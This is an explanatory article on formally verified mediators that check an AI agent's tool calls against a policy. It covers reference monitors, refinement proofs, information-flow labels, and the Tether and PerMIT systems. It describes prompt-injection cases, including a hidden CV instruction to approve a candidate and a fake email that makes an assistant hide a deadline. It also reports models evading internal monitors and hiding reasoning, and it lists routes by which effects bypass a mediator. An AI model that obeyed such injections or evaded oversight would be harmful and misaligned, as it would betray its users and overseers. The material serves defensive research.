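# What Verified Enforcement Guarantees, and Does Not, Around an Unverified AI Agent

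## Reference monitors, proofs and agents that act through tools

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by requesting actions, such as reading a file or sending a message. Verified enforcement limits what an agent can do without requiring anyone to understand the agent itself. Engineers place software called a mediator between the agent and the outside world, where it checks each requested action against a written policy and allows or refuses it. Nobody can yet prove how a language model will behave, but the mediator is ordinary software, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such software meets its specification. The approach combines the reference monitor, an idea from the computer security of the early 1970s, with modern proof-checking tools.

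### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, the agent framework, which runs a loop. The framework sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments (for example, the tool "read file" with the path of a file). The framework carries out the call, adds the result to the record and starts the loop again.

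The model therefore never touches the file or the mail server directly. Other software carries out its requests, so each request can be checked before it is executed. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents with a typical arrangement. A Python program forwards each tool call to a verified core, which checks the call against the state of the task and deducts it from any quota or approval before the tool runs. The core also processes each result on its way back, and nothing in a tool's response can change the rules.

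How much a mediator can determine from a request depends on the agent's tools. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives PocketFlow, a very small framework, an interface with only four kinds of action. Coding agents are harder to mediate because they typically run shell commands, and a single command can start a program that opens dozens of files and contacts a server. For these agents, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network traffic, and uses the recorded system calls to determine what the command did. It applies the changes only if the policy permits everything the command did.

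### Why nobody vouches for the model

Training shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting an enormous number of numerical parameters, and no one has described the resulting behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Moon and Varshney point out that the usual safety methods, from alignment training to reading the model's written reasoning, depend on properties of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify.

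Reading a model's written reasoning may even be getting less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. It also reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to perform sabotage tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar ability to control written reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

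Another reason to distrust an agent is that text it reads while working can redirect it, a weakness security researchers call prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may follow it. Databases once had a comparable problem, which programmers solved by marking user input as data that the database engine never executes. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model has no separate channel for instructions and predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it.

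With an agent, the consequence is an action, not just a wrong answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an email assistant whose user asks about urgent messages. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant makes the tool call, and the user sees an ordinary-looking summary. This was one of 41 scenarios in a public competition, where 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers had an easier task than they would in real life because they could see the whole conversation before writing their text.

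Newer models have superseded those 13 and do much better. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model, which cuts failures by a factor of about eighteen. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, though attackers still got through 2.0% of the time on a more general test that allowed them 15 attempts. These tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried, and an attacker can keep trying. David C advises relying more on deterministic safeguards outside the model, which constrain what the system can do even after an injection has worked.

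In designing their mediator, Sistla and colleagues assume that an adversary fully controls the agent's actions and knows the entire policy, but cannot alter the mediator. Under that assumption, it does not matter whether a harmful request comes from an injection, a flaw in training or an honest mistake.

### Anderson's reference monitor

The United States Air Force faced a version of this problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's findings. The panel worried most about what it called the malicious user, who, much like an agent, already has legitimate access and can run arbitrary programs from the inside.

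The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

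- It must be tamperproof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equated the size requirement with being "capable of being proved to be correct".

The requirements are hard to meet together, as the study's own example shows. On one Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf. One could instead count the whole operating system as the monitor, but it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

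Anderson was explicit that the reference monitor concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, guards and locks protect the equipment, nobody is tampering with the communication lines, and the hardware works. Security engineers now use the term "trusted base" for everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover.

Every mediator for agents has a trusted base, which is usually much bigger than the mediator. Sistla and colleagues list the operating system's kernel, the software that traces system calls, the file-system layer, the network proxy, their own procedure for inferring what a command did, and the Lean tools. The kernel alone is a lot to trust. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code and cites about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. Moon and Varshney's list includes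 the policy, since their proof shows that the software follows the policy, not that the policy is good. *Agenra* includes human reviewers in its trusted base, because its core checks that an approval exists and has not already been used, but not whether the reviewer judged well.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Testing tries a program on some inputs. Anderson noted that this is a weak way to establish security, because when hired attackers fail to break into a system, we still don't know whether it is secure. A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test.

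To prove anything about a program, one needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program may do. A common method is the refinement proof, which shows that the simpler specification allows everything the program can do. The proof pairs states of the program with states of the specification. It shows that the two starting states match, and that from any matching pair, each step the program could take corresponds to a step the specification permits and leads to another matching pair. By induction, every run of the program stays within the specification, however long it lasts.

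Such proofs are long and tedious, and people make mistakes in them, so a computer checks them. The checker can be small even when the proof is huge, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. It also makes no difference who found the proof. Moon and Varshney had language models write theirs. Three tools come up repeatedly in work on verified software:

- Lean is a programming language and proof assistant with a small trusted core that checks every proof.
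- Dafny is a programming language in which the author writes conditions next to the code and an automatic verifier tries to prove them.
- Isabelle is a proof assistant, and the developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 used it for their proofs.

A correct proof can coexist with a result that nobody wanted. Consider a mediator for outgoing messages, five lines long:

```
def send(recipient, text):
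    if recipient in approved:
        deliver(recipient, text)
    else:
        refuse()
```

Suppose the specification is that every delivered message goes to an address on the approved list. The proof is that the program delivers messages only in the third line, and it reaches that line only when the test in the second line has succeeded. This is true for every recipient and every text, including any a hostile agent might supply.

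Now suppose the agent sends the company's payroll to a supplier whose address is on the list. The program has worked as specified and the theorem is still true, because the specification restricts only the recipient, not the text or the number of messages. The agent may also send the supplier the same message a thousand times. A program that refused every message would satisfy the specification too, so proving that a mediator never allows anything forbidden does not prove that it allows anything at all. Somebody has to notice what is missing and write a better specification, because a better proof would not help. Heiser explains that proof alone can never finish this work, since what people expect of a specification is informal and there is nothing precise to prove it against. One can get closer by proving particular properties of the specification.

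### Labels

Repairing the toy specification would require giving the mediator information about the text. Inspecting the words is unreliable because the same information can take many forms. Labels instead record where data came from. A label marks how secret or trusted a piece of data is, and the mediator carries it along when the data is copied or combined.

Sistla and colleagues use two labels in their main example, Public and Sensitive. They write Public ⊑ Sensitive, meaning that Public is the less restrictive of the two. When data with different labels comes together, the result takes the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each ingredient. The symbol for this operation, the join, is ⊔:

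- Public ⊔ Public = Public
- Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive
- Sensitive ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive

A single Sensitive ingredient is enough to make the whole Sensitive.

In the example, a company's inventory file is initially labeled Sensitive and a status report Public, and the policy permits uploads only of Public files. The mediator allows the agent to upload the report. It also allows the agent to copy the inventory into the report, but then relabels the report Sensitive. When the agent issues an identical upload command, the mediator refuses it. A mediator that kept no record of earlier actions would have to treat the two uploads alike. The upload is still refused if the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, because the label follows each copy.

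The agent's working memory also needs a label, T. When the agent reads a file labelled L, T becomes T ⊔ L, and whatever the agent writes afterwards takes on T. The mediator cannot track how the model used the file, so it treats everything the model writes afterwards as something that might depend on it. Copying one file directly to another does not change T, because the data never passes through the model.

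This caution makes Tether block some harmless runs. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having flowed into the second, even when the written data had nothing to do with the first file. On two benchmarks of realistic coding tasks, Sistla and colleagues found that Tether blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs within its scope. Those rates seem tolerable for many uses, though someone who runs an agent all day would notice the blocked runs.

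The same method can track trust. Untrusted is the more restrictive label, so a summary that draws on both the user's instructions and a stranger's email is labelled Untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines a monitor with a state that changes after each step of the agent, so the monitor can, for instance, withdraw a tool once the agent has read something untrusted. David C quotes a similar rule of thumb, that a model processing someone's information should have no more privileges than that person has. A system that tracks both secrecy and trust gives each piece of data two labels, and combines the secrecy labels separately from the trust labels.

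### Four premises

Moon and Varshney identify three ways in which a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof might not go through, in which case Dafny rejects it before anyone relies on it. An effect might bypass the interface that the proof describes, or the policy might not capture what people intended, and Dafny can detect neither of these. Their formal description also omits timing and hardware behaviour. An end-to-end guarantee therefore needs four premises:

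1. **Every effect passes through the mediator.** Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. It can fail quietly: *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the boundary of the whole system, notes that a monitor placed at the level of tool calls sees only the actions that an agent declares.
2. **The written policy matches what people meant.** The toy program fails here. *Kairos* goes further and holds that a monitor cannot have a full specification of intent in advance, so that a simple choice between allowing and refusing will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through.
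3. **The mediator and the machine beneath it behave as the formal description assumes.** Compilers, operating systems and processors all come in here. Heiser's team extended its proof down to the binary code, and it still depends on a processor that does what its manual promises.
4. **No information escapes by a route that the formal description omits.** A secret can leave through something that nobody designed for communication, a covert channel, such as the time an operation takes. The standard description of a processor deliberately leaves timing out, as Heiser notes, and a proof that rests on it cannot rule out leaks of that kind.

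## What the proof says when the agent may do anything

Moon and Varshney assume almost nothing about the requests a mediator will receive. In their formal model, the agent is a procedure that returns an action, and the action only has to have the right type. If the interface offers reads and tool calls, the agent returns a read or a tool call, but the path or tool name can be anything. The proof does not mention the agent's training, prompt or motives.

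They call this havoc oracle semantics. In some of the languages that program verifiers use internally, "havoc" is a command that gives a variable an arbitrary value, so anything proved afterwards must be true for every value. An oracle here is a procedure that supplies answers with no account of where they come from.

For a rule that can be checked on a single run, the theorem covers an agent that plans ahead just as fully as one that picks its actions at random. A planning agent may know the policy by heart, adapt to every refusal and obey instructions that a stranger hid in an email, but in any given run it still produces some sequence of actions, and the theorem covers every sequence.

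The proof can't rely on good behaviour either. If a mediator is safe only because the model nearly always describes its own requests honestly, the proof will fail, since the havoc agent can also describe them dishonestly. The engineers will then have to find a mediator that doesn't depend on the description. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) takes the same approach to skills, the add-on packages that give agents new abilities. It treats the language model as a non-deterministic adversary and argues that a method that doesn't look inside the model cannot take a stronger position. Knowing how the model behaves on average would add reassurance beyond the proof.

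### Steps, events and the policy

A transition system describes a machine by the states it can be in and the steps it can take. In this theorem, a step has four parts: the state s before the step, the action a that the agent returned, the boundary event e that the mediator emits, and the state s′ after the step. A boundary event is the formal model's representation of an effect on the outside world, such as "read this path". A refusal is also a step, and its event records only that nothing happened outside.

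The policy is a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′), a condition that is true or false of any single step. A rule about folders depends only on the event e. A limit on the number of steps also depends on the state s, which holds the count so far, and a rule that every read must be logged depends on the state afterwards, s′. But a rule that the agent's answers must be true can't be written this way, because s, a, e and s′ don't determine whether an answer is true. Moon and Varshney call the properties that do fit "boundary-enforceable", and they leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation to other methods.

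### The theorem and its proof

The theorem involves two transition systems. One is the specification, M, with a policy Π_M. The other, I, is a model of how the mediator actually operates, with its own policy Π_I. A relation R records which states of the two systems correspond, and a relation Q does the same for events. The proof needs three conditions:

- (R1) Every starting state of I corresponds under R to a starting state of M.
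- (R2) Suppose s_I and s_M correspond, and on action a the mediator goes from s_I to s_I′ and emits e_I. Then M can also take a step on the same action a, from s_M to some s_M′ with some event e_M, such that the new states correspond under R and the events correspond under Q.
- (R3) If two steps correspond in this way and M's step satisfies Π_M, then the mediator's step satisfies Π_I.

The soundness theorem is that if R1, R2 and R3 hold, and M satisfies Π_M at every step of every run, whatever the agent returns, then the mediator satisfies Π_I at every step of every run, whatever the agent returns.

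The proof is the usual induction for refinement proofs, with the agent's actions added. By R1, M can start in a state that matches the mediator's initial state. Each time the agent returns another action, the mediator takes a step and, by R2, M can take a matching step on the same action. Repeating this builds a complete run of M that matches the mediator's run step by step. Every step of M's run satisfies Π_M, and by R3 the mediator's matching step does too.

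The agent appears only once in this argument, where it "returns another action", and the argument depends only on that action's type.

A policy is often too weak to be proved by induction on its own, so the Dafny proof also maintains a set of additional facts, called an invariant. One such fact is that the recorded history is as long as the step counter implies. The proof guarantees three things about the records of any run: every path the agent has read starts with the permitted folder, every tool it has called is on the list, and the step count is within its limit.

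### An unruly agent with three steps

A small example has the same three limits. The agent may read files under `/work/reports/`, may call two tools, `search` and `calendar`, and has three steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, each read or tool call that goes ahead uses one step and a refusal uses none. The agent then makes seven requests:

| Request | Steps used before | Boundary event | Steps used after |
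|---|---|---|---|
| Read `/work/reports/march.txt` | 0 | read `/work/reports/march.txt` | 1 |
| Read `/home/anna/diary.txt` | 1 | none | 1 |
| Call `email` | 1 | none | 1 |
| Call `search` | 1 | call `search` | 2 |
| Call `search` | 2 | call `search` | 3 |
| Read `/work/reports/april.txt` | 3 | none | 3 |
| Call `calendar` | 3 | none | 3 |

Seven requests produce three events outside. The mediator refuses the diary because of its path and the email because that tool is not on the list. It refuses the April report and the calendar only because the agent has no steps left.

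To prove that this always works, suppose the record is in order so far, with n steps used and n at most 3. Suppose the next request is a read. If the path starts with the folder's name and n is less than 3, the mediator emits the event and the count becomes n + 1, which is still at most 3. If either test fails, the record stays as it was. The same reasoning applies to tool calls. This completes the proof, which covers infinitely many possible paths and runs of any length. Testing would be harder, because an agent with only ten different requests to choose from can make ten million different sequences of seven.

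The example also shows that the result must be read literally. The agent can repeat a refused request forever, because no rule limits refusals. It can put anything into a search query. The path test only compares characters, so it doesn't guarantee that the file the operating system opens is really in that folder. That depends on the file system, which the model doesn't include.

### From the model to the deployed system

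So far the theorem is about a mathematical object. A corollary applies it to a running system by assuming effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the world only through the mediator's modelled actions. The running software must therefore give the agent no way to cause an external effect except through the compiled, verified loop and its typed interface. If this holds and the rest of the trusted base works, the policy permits every effect the agent has on the world.

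Dafny can't check this assumption, because it is about everything else on the machine. If someone installs a plug-in that sends email without going through the loop, the email goes out even though the theorem is still true and all seven rows of the table stay the same.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a theorem of the same kind. Its agents test websites for security flaws, so the same request can be legitimate at one address and an attack at another. A contract sets out which targets are in scope, which actions the agent may take, how much of each resource it may use and where its findings may go. The monitor checks each new event against the contract, taking all earlier events into account. If the budget is 10,000 requests, for example, the monitor permits the 10,000th request but not the 10,001st.

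In the worked example, a client permits two kinds of read request, GET and HEAD, to any subdomain of example.com. The monitor allows the agent's request for a page there, but the server redirects the agent to a different domain. The monitor blocks the follow-up request because the new address is out of scope. When a hidden instruction on a web page tells the agent to send findings to an outsider's server, the monitor blocks that request for the same reason, so it does not need to detect the injection. The theorem holds even if the agent has a backdoor or is only pretending to be aligned, and Lean has checked its formal core.

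David and colleagues call their version of effect exclusivity the Effect Observability Assumption, and they spell out more of its requirements. Every effect must reach the monitor before it happens, and the monitor must receive a correct description of it. Their monitor doesn't inspect the contents of a message, so its rules on disclosure work only if the software around the tool correctly declares what kind of data the message carries. If the event misdescribes an effect, the monitor can allow it even though the policy forbids it.

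### The PocketFlow verification

Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, for their test. A developer lays out a workflow as a graph. Each node does a piece of work and then emits an action, and a loop follows the arrow whose label matches that action. The researchers verified this loop for an interface with four action variants and for the three rules in the example above, on folders, tools and the number of steps.

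They did so for two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Language models did most of the work, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploring the code and Claude Opus 4.7 writing the specifications and proofs.

If a model can see the code when it writes its own specification, it may simply describe what the code does. The code will then satisfy the specification whether or not it is safe. The researchers therefore had the model write the safety property without seeing the implementation, and compared this with runs in which it could see everything, for a total of four runs.

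Each specification also had to pass three checks before the final verification. First, Dafny had to parse and type-check it within thirty seconds. Then the researchers' software removed the contents of the proof, and Dafny had to reject the result, because a specification that an empty proof can satisfy requires nothing. Finally, a model put a plausible mistake into the proof, and Dafny had to reject that version too.

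Every path through the two workflows passed, and Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Runs in which the model had access to the code used 25% to 56% more tokens than runs in which it didn't. When the prepared template for the safety property didn't match the workflow, one of the resulting guarantees was true only because it applied to nothing, and the checks missed this.

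These numbers are encouraging for a very small program. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously verified an agent framework in this way. A production framework may offer dozens of kinds of action and much more complicated logic, and each new kind of action adds cases to the proof, so the costs of the PocketFlow runs are not much of a guide to the cost of verifying one. The researchers name larger frameworks such as LangChain as the next test.

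### What remains to trust

Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and the Python is what runs. In the translated program the agent is an external function that the loop calls whenever it needs an action. The researchers fed this program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. That is a test of the translation, not a proof of it, so the translator belongs to the trusted base. The full list is:

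- the policy Π_I;
- the definitions of R and Q, which match states and events;
- the boundary that is supposed to make effect exclusivity true;
- the code that turns the model's raw text into an action of the right type and hands it to the loop;
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler.

The parser on this list handles whatever the agent writes, but Moon and Varshney trust it only to produce an action of the right type. If it misreads that text and produces the wrong action, the loop still checks the action against the policy, so the user may get a useless result but not a forbidden one.

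Their three sources of failure in a deployed system correspond to different parts of the argument. A failed refinement proof means that R1, R2 or R3 doesn't hold, and Dafny reports this before anyone deploys the mediator. In what they call an effect-faithfulness gap, the corollary fails because some real effect bypasses the modelled events. A property-completeness gap means that Π_I doesn't capture the intended safety policy. In the small example, the email plug-in creates an effect-faithfulness gap, and unrestricted search queries would be a property-completeness gap if the company had wanted to keep the March report secret.

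If the compiler makes a mistake, the proof still succeeds and the policy may be exactly right, but the Python does something the model doesn't. Such a mistake doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. It is probably closest to an effect-faithfulness gap, since in both cases the events in the model no longer match what happens.

### Why a shell command nearly empties the theorem

Suppose the company in the example adds a third tool, `shell`, which runs any command on the computer. The proof still holds with one more name on the list. Every path that the read action has recorded is still in the folder, every tool call is on the list, and the agent still has three steps. But the agent can now use one of those steps to delete every file its account can reach. The model records this as the event "call `shell`", and the policy allows it.

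The theorem still holds, but it now excludes very little, because all the consequences that matter occur within a single event. The guarantee is only as good as the limits on the shell itself. This is why Moon and Varshney say the result is stronger when the interface is narrower. If the interface has no action for sending email, the agent cannot request one, and nobody has to write a rule about which emails are acceptable. They say the guarantee holds however capable the model is, but only for the modelled actions.

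The company could keep a shell but allow only a few specific commands with arguments in a fixed form, which would amount to a narrow interface. Or it could write the policy about what a command did to a disposable copy of the files, as Sistla and colleagues do with Tether. This makes the guarantee meaningful again, but adds the kernel and the tracing software to the trusted base.

A narrow interface also limits the agent's usefulness, and someone has to design and verify each action. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* reserves proof for the few skills that can do serious damage, such as those that make payments or start new processes, on the expectation that tests will be enough for most others. This division seems sensible, provided that a skill without a proof can't cause the same effects in another way.

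### PerMIT and the agent's memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions needs more than checks on its outgoing actions. A web page can plant a false instruction or fact in those notes, and the agent may act on it weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* relies on the monitor to approve each read before the model sees any untrusted material. Its deployment assumptions fail when an agent retrieves memories across sessions.

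*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) offers a mediator for this case. It divides the work between two models. The protected model plans and calls tools. The second model can search the untrusted part of the memory but has no tools. When the protected model needs something from that part, it receives a handle that it can pass to a tool but cannot read. Before the tool runs, a confirmation gate displays the content behind the handle, its source, and the user's original instruction. The user, or a model acting as verifier, then accepts or rejects the content.

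Suppose a malicious web page contains a false account number for one of the user's suppliers. When the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, the protected model can pass the payment tool only a handle. The gate shows the user the number and the page it came from. If the user rejects the number, it never reaches the payment tool.

There are two theorems. One, called Action Integrity, guarantees that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value the user has accepted, byte for byte, for that tool. Like the PocketFlow theorem, it concerns single runs and holds whatever the agent does.

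The other, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs. The user types the same things in both, but the untrusted memory may be completely different. Write DT for the display transcript, the record of everything the gate displayed and everything the user decided there, and Beh for the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then, for runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ of the same length:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

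If the displays and decisions are the same, the agent does the same things, so hidden memory can influence the agent only through something that appears in the transcript. The theorem does not rule out persuasion by what the gate displays.

Jiang and colleagues let the agent follow any strategy, however hostile. A strategy is a rule that determines the agent's next operation from what it has seen and a supply of random numbers. They keep the strategy and the random numbers the same in both runs, so any difference in the agent's behaviour must come from a difference in what it has seen. If they instead allowed every sequence of actions, the agent could act differently in the two runs for no reason, and the theorem would be false.

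Both theorems assume that the software labels data by its source alone, that stored items never change, and that the gate displays exactly what will flow. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends to authorise it. The experiments show how much depends on that last assumption. They used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attack lies dormant in memory until a later session, with four models that newer ones have since replaced. With ordinary retrieval and no defence, attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded 80% of the time. When the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded 10% of the time with GLM-5 and with Kimi K2.5, and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When a language model did the checking, no attack succeeded, but this is shown only for this benchmark because the researchers did not search for attacks tailored to the model at the gate.

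Lean has checked both theorems for a single user, over runs of any length. Several parts remain ordinary paper proofs:

- the integration of batch operations into complete runs, although Lean has checked the batch gate separately;
- approvals that persist from a tool call that was later abandoned;
- comparisons that begin in the middle of a run;
- the step from people who react to what they see to the fixed lists of decisions that the Lean model uses;
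- everything about sharing memories among users.

The shared version gives a different, probabilistic guarantee. Once enough users have endorsed a memory, it becomes available to everyone without further checks, and the theorem bounds the probability that a poisoned memory gets enough endorsements. The bound depends on how often honest reviewers notice poison, and is 0.896% per attempt in one illustrative setting.

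Formalizing the theorems in Lean revealed three mistakes in the specification. The most instructive concerned what happens when a user accepts an untrusted item. Relabelling the item in place would have exposed an identifier that depended on how much untrusted material the attacker had caused the system to store. A careful reader of a paper proof could easily miss this leak. The corrected design makes a copy with a new identifier. The Lean proofs do not establish that any deployed software matches the model.

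Jiang and colleagues exclude timing, termination and a compromised harness, the software that enforces the rules. They also point out that Action Integrity covers the values that reach a tool, not the decision to use it. A sensitive tool that takes no arguments therefore satisfies the theorem automatically, whenever the agent runs it.

Approval covers a value and a tool, and it doesn't expire. It isn't tied to a purpose or to the other arguments in the call. If a user approves an address for the email tool on one occasion and the text of a confidential message for the same tool on another, the agent may send that text to that address without asking again.

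## Whether every effect passes through the mediator

The proofs take effect exclusivity for granted. Suppose a company gives its agent a calendar tool, and the policy lets the agent look up appointments. The assumption could fail in three ways:

- **An effect goes round the mediator.** The agent's process has a network connection of its own, so a message can leave without the mediator ever receiving a request.
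- **A tool does more than it declares.** The mediator allows the agent to look up an appointment, but the tool also sends the appointment to the firm that wrote the tool.
- **The translation into modelled actions misses something.** The mediator watches the tool run and records that it read the calendar file, but doesn't recognise the operation with which the tool also changed that file.

A single incident can fit more than one of these descriptions, but each has a different remedy. The company may have to close a route, stop trusting a declaration, or improve the software that interprets what it observes.

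### Going round the mediator

Agents increasingly install new tools while they work, and any of these could bypass the mediator. David and colleagues show that no method of examining tools before admitting them can be both reliable and complete.

No checker can always tell whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. If one could, then for any program, we could build a tool that runs the program and attempts the forbidden effect only if the program finishes. Checking that tool would tell us whether the program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. A checker could reject every tool it can't show to be harmless, but it would then reject some harmless ones.

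The alternative is to confine the tool while it runs. David and colleagues recommend a sandbox in which every route to the outside leads through the mediator, so that nobody has to predict what the tool will attempt. Engineers can gather fairly good evidence that a sandbox does this by listing everything the confined process can reach, attempting each kind of effect from inside, and confirming that the mediator receives the request first and that a refusal stops the effect. This evidence still depends on the kernel, which enforces the sandbox.

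How easily software can bypass the mediator also depends on where the mediator sits. The kernel handles every network connection, so a mediator there is hard to bypass. But the web-testing contract in David and colleagues' example permits only read requests, and on an encrypted connection the kernel can't distinguish these from requests that submit data. A mediator enforcing that contract has to sit higher up, for instance in a proxy or in the code around the tool, where the request is still readable but more of the machine's software can bypass the mediator.

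### Tools that do more than they declare

Whether "look up an appointment" is harmless depends on code that a mediator of tool calls never examines.

Many agents get their tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. Each tool normally comes with a plain-language description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares these descriptions with the code for 2,214 servers. The description and code disagreed for 9.93% of the tools, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one such tool. The mismatches were concentrated in a fairly small group of servers that had them repeatedly.

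Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases. If each case is one tool, about one tool in forty changes something its description doesn't mention. An agent with twenty tools picked at random would have roughly a 40% chance of having at least one such tool.

Many of these probably result from careless documentation rather than attacks. But the policy fails the same way, because whoever wrote a rule based on the description has permitted something they didn't know about. A company that writes its own tools and reviews their code should do better than these figures.

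Running a tool under observation is a more reliable check than reading its description, although one run shows only what the tool did that time. If the tool is a service on someone else's computer, a local mediator can record the request and the response, but not what the service did in between. For that, the company can rely only on the provider's account or an audit.

### How Tether interprets a command

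Sistla and colleagues designed Tether for agents that run shell commands. These commands come with no useful declaration, so Tether relies entirely on observation. Its Isolate component runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file or contact a server. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request until the policy engine has returned a decision on what the command has done so far.

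Isolate translates this raw record into a vocabulary of 11 actions. The policy engine, written in Lean, receives only these actions. It keeps a state with three parts: T, the label on the agent's working memory; P, the agent's privileges (ordinary user or administrator); and σ, a table that gives the label of every file and network address.

| Action | What happened | What changes in the state |
|---|---|---|
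| `read` | The agent received data from a file | T also takes on the file's label |
| `recvNet` | The agent received data from the network | T also takes on the sender's label |
| `write` | The agent put data into a file | The file also takes on T |
| `create` | A new file appeared | Its contents get the label T |
| `delete` | A file disappeared | Its label returns to the least restrictive |
| `copy` | Data went from one file to another | The destination gets the source's label |
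| `concatenate` | Data from several files went into one | The destination gets the join of their labels |
| `downloadNet` | Data went from the network to a file | The file gets the sender's label |
| `sendNet` | The agent sent data to the network | Nothing |
| `uploadNet` | The contents of a file went to the network | Nothing |
| `escalatePrivilege` | The agent obtained new privileges | P |

(For copies and downloads, the destination also takes on a label that belongs to its folder.)

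The engine applies the policy Π to the current state S and an action a. If Π(S, a) is "allow", the engine moves to the state δ(S, a), where δ stands for the changes in the table. If it is "deny", the engine stays in S, so a refused action can't alter any labels. The Lean definition used in the proofs is also the program that makes the decisions, so nobody has to show that two versions agree.

The earlier example of the inventory and the status report, in which the agent may upload only Public files, consists of three commands.

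| Command | System calls | Action that Isolate reports | Label of the report beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Open and read the report, connect, send | `uploadNet` from the report to the outside site | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Open and read the inventory, write to the report | `copy` from the inventory to the report | Public | Allow, and relabel the report Sensitive |
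| Upload the report | Open and read the report, connect, send | `uploadNet` from the report to the outside site | Sensitive | Deny, and drop the request |

The first and third rows differ only in σ. When the engine refuses the third command, the program has already tried to send the data, but the proxy is still holding the request.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of the 24-rule policy in their experiments. One is that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network, and that data labelled Sensitive reaches only local machines and the application's own services. The proofs hold for any starting state and any sequence of allowed actions, however long.

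They begin with the actions the engine receives, though. If Isolate failed to report the copy in the second row, σ would still label the report Public and the engine would allow the third command. The theorem would still be true of the actions the engine received, even though the inventory had leaked.

### The semantic contract

Sistla and colleagues call the mapping from observed behaviour to actions the "semantic contract", and their guarantees hold only if Isolate satisfies it. They tested this but did not prove it. A proof would need a formal account of what every relevant system call does, and Linux offers many ways to do the same thing. For example, a user can copy a file with the copy command, a chain of other commands, or a few lines of Python.

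It is also generally impossible to tell from system calls alone exactly where data went, so Tether assumes a flow wherever there could have been one. This protects against uncertainty about operations that Isolate recognises, but not against operations that Isolate misses.

To test the contract, the researchers used fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. The difficulty with fuzzing a translator is knowing the right answer, and their method avoids it by starting from the answer:

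1. A generator draws a random diagram of which files flow into which, beginning with files whose labels it knows.
2. It converts the diagram directly into the correct list of actions. The policy engine processes this list and produces a reference decision and a reference set of labels.
3. The generator also turns the diagram into a real shell script, picking a real mechanism at random for each flow.
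4. Isolate runs the script and infers a list of actions, which goes to the same policy engine. If the decision or the labels differ from the reference, the translation is wrong somewhere.

This tests combinations that nobody would think to write by hand. But the generator can pick only from mechanisms its developers put into it, and if they forgot a mechanism when they wrote Isolate, they could easily forget it here too.

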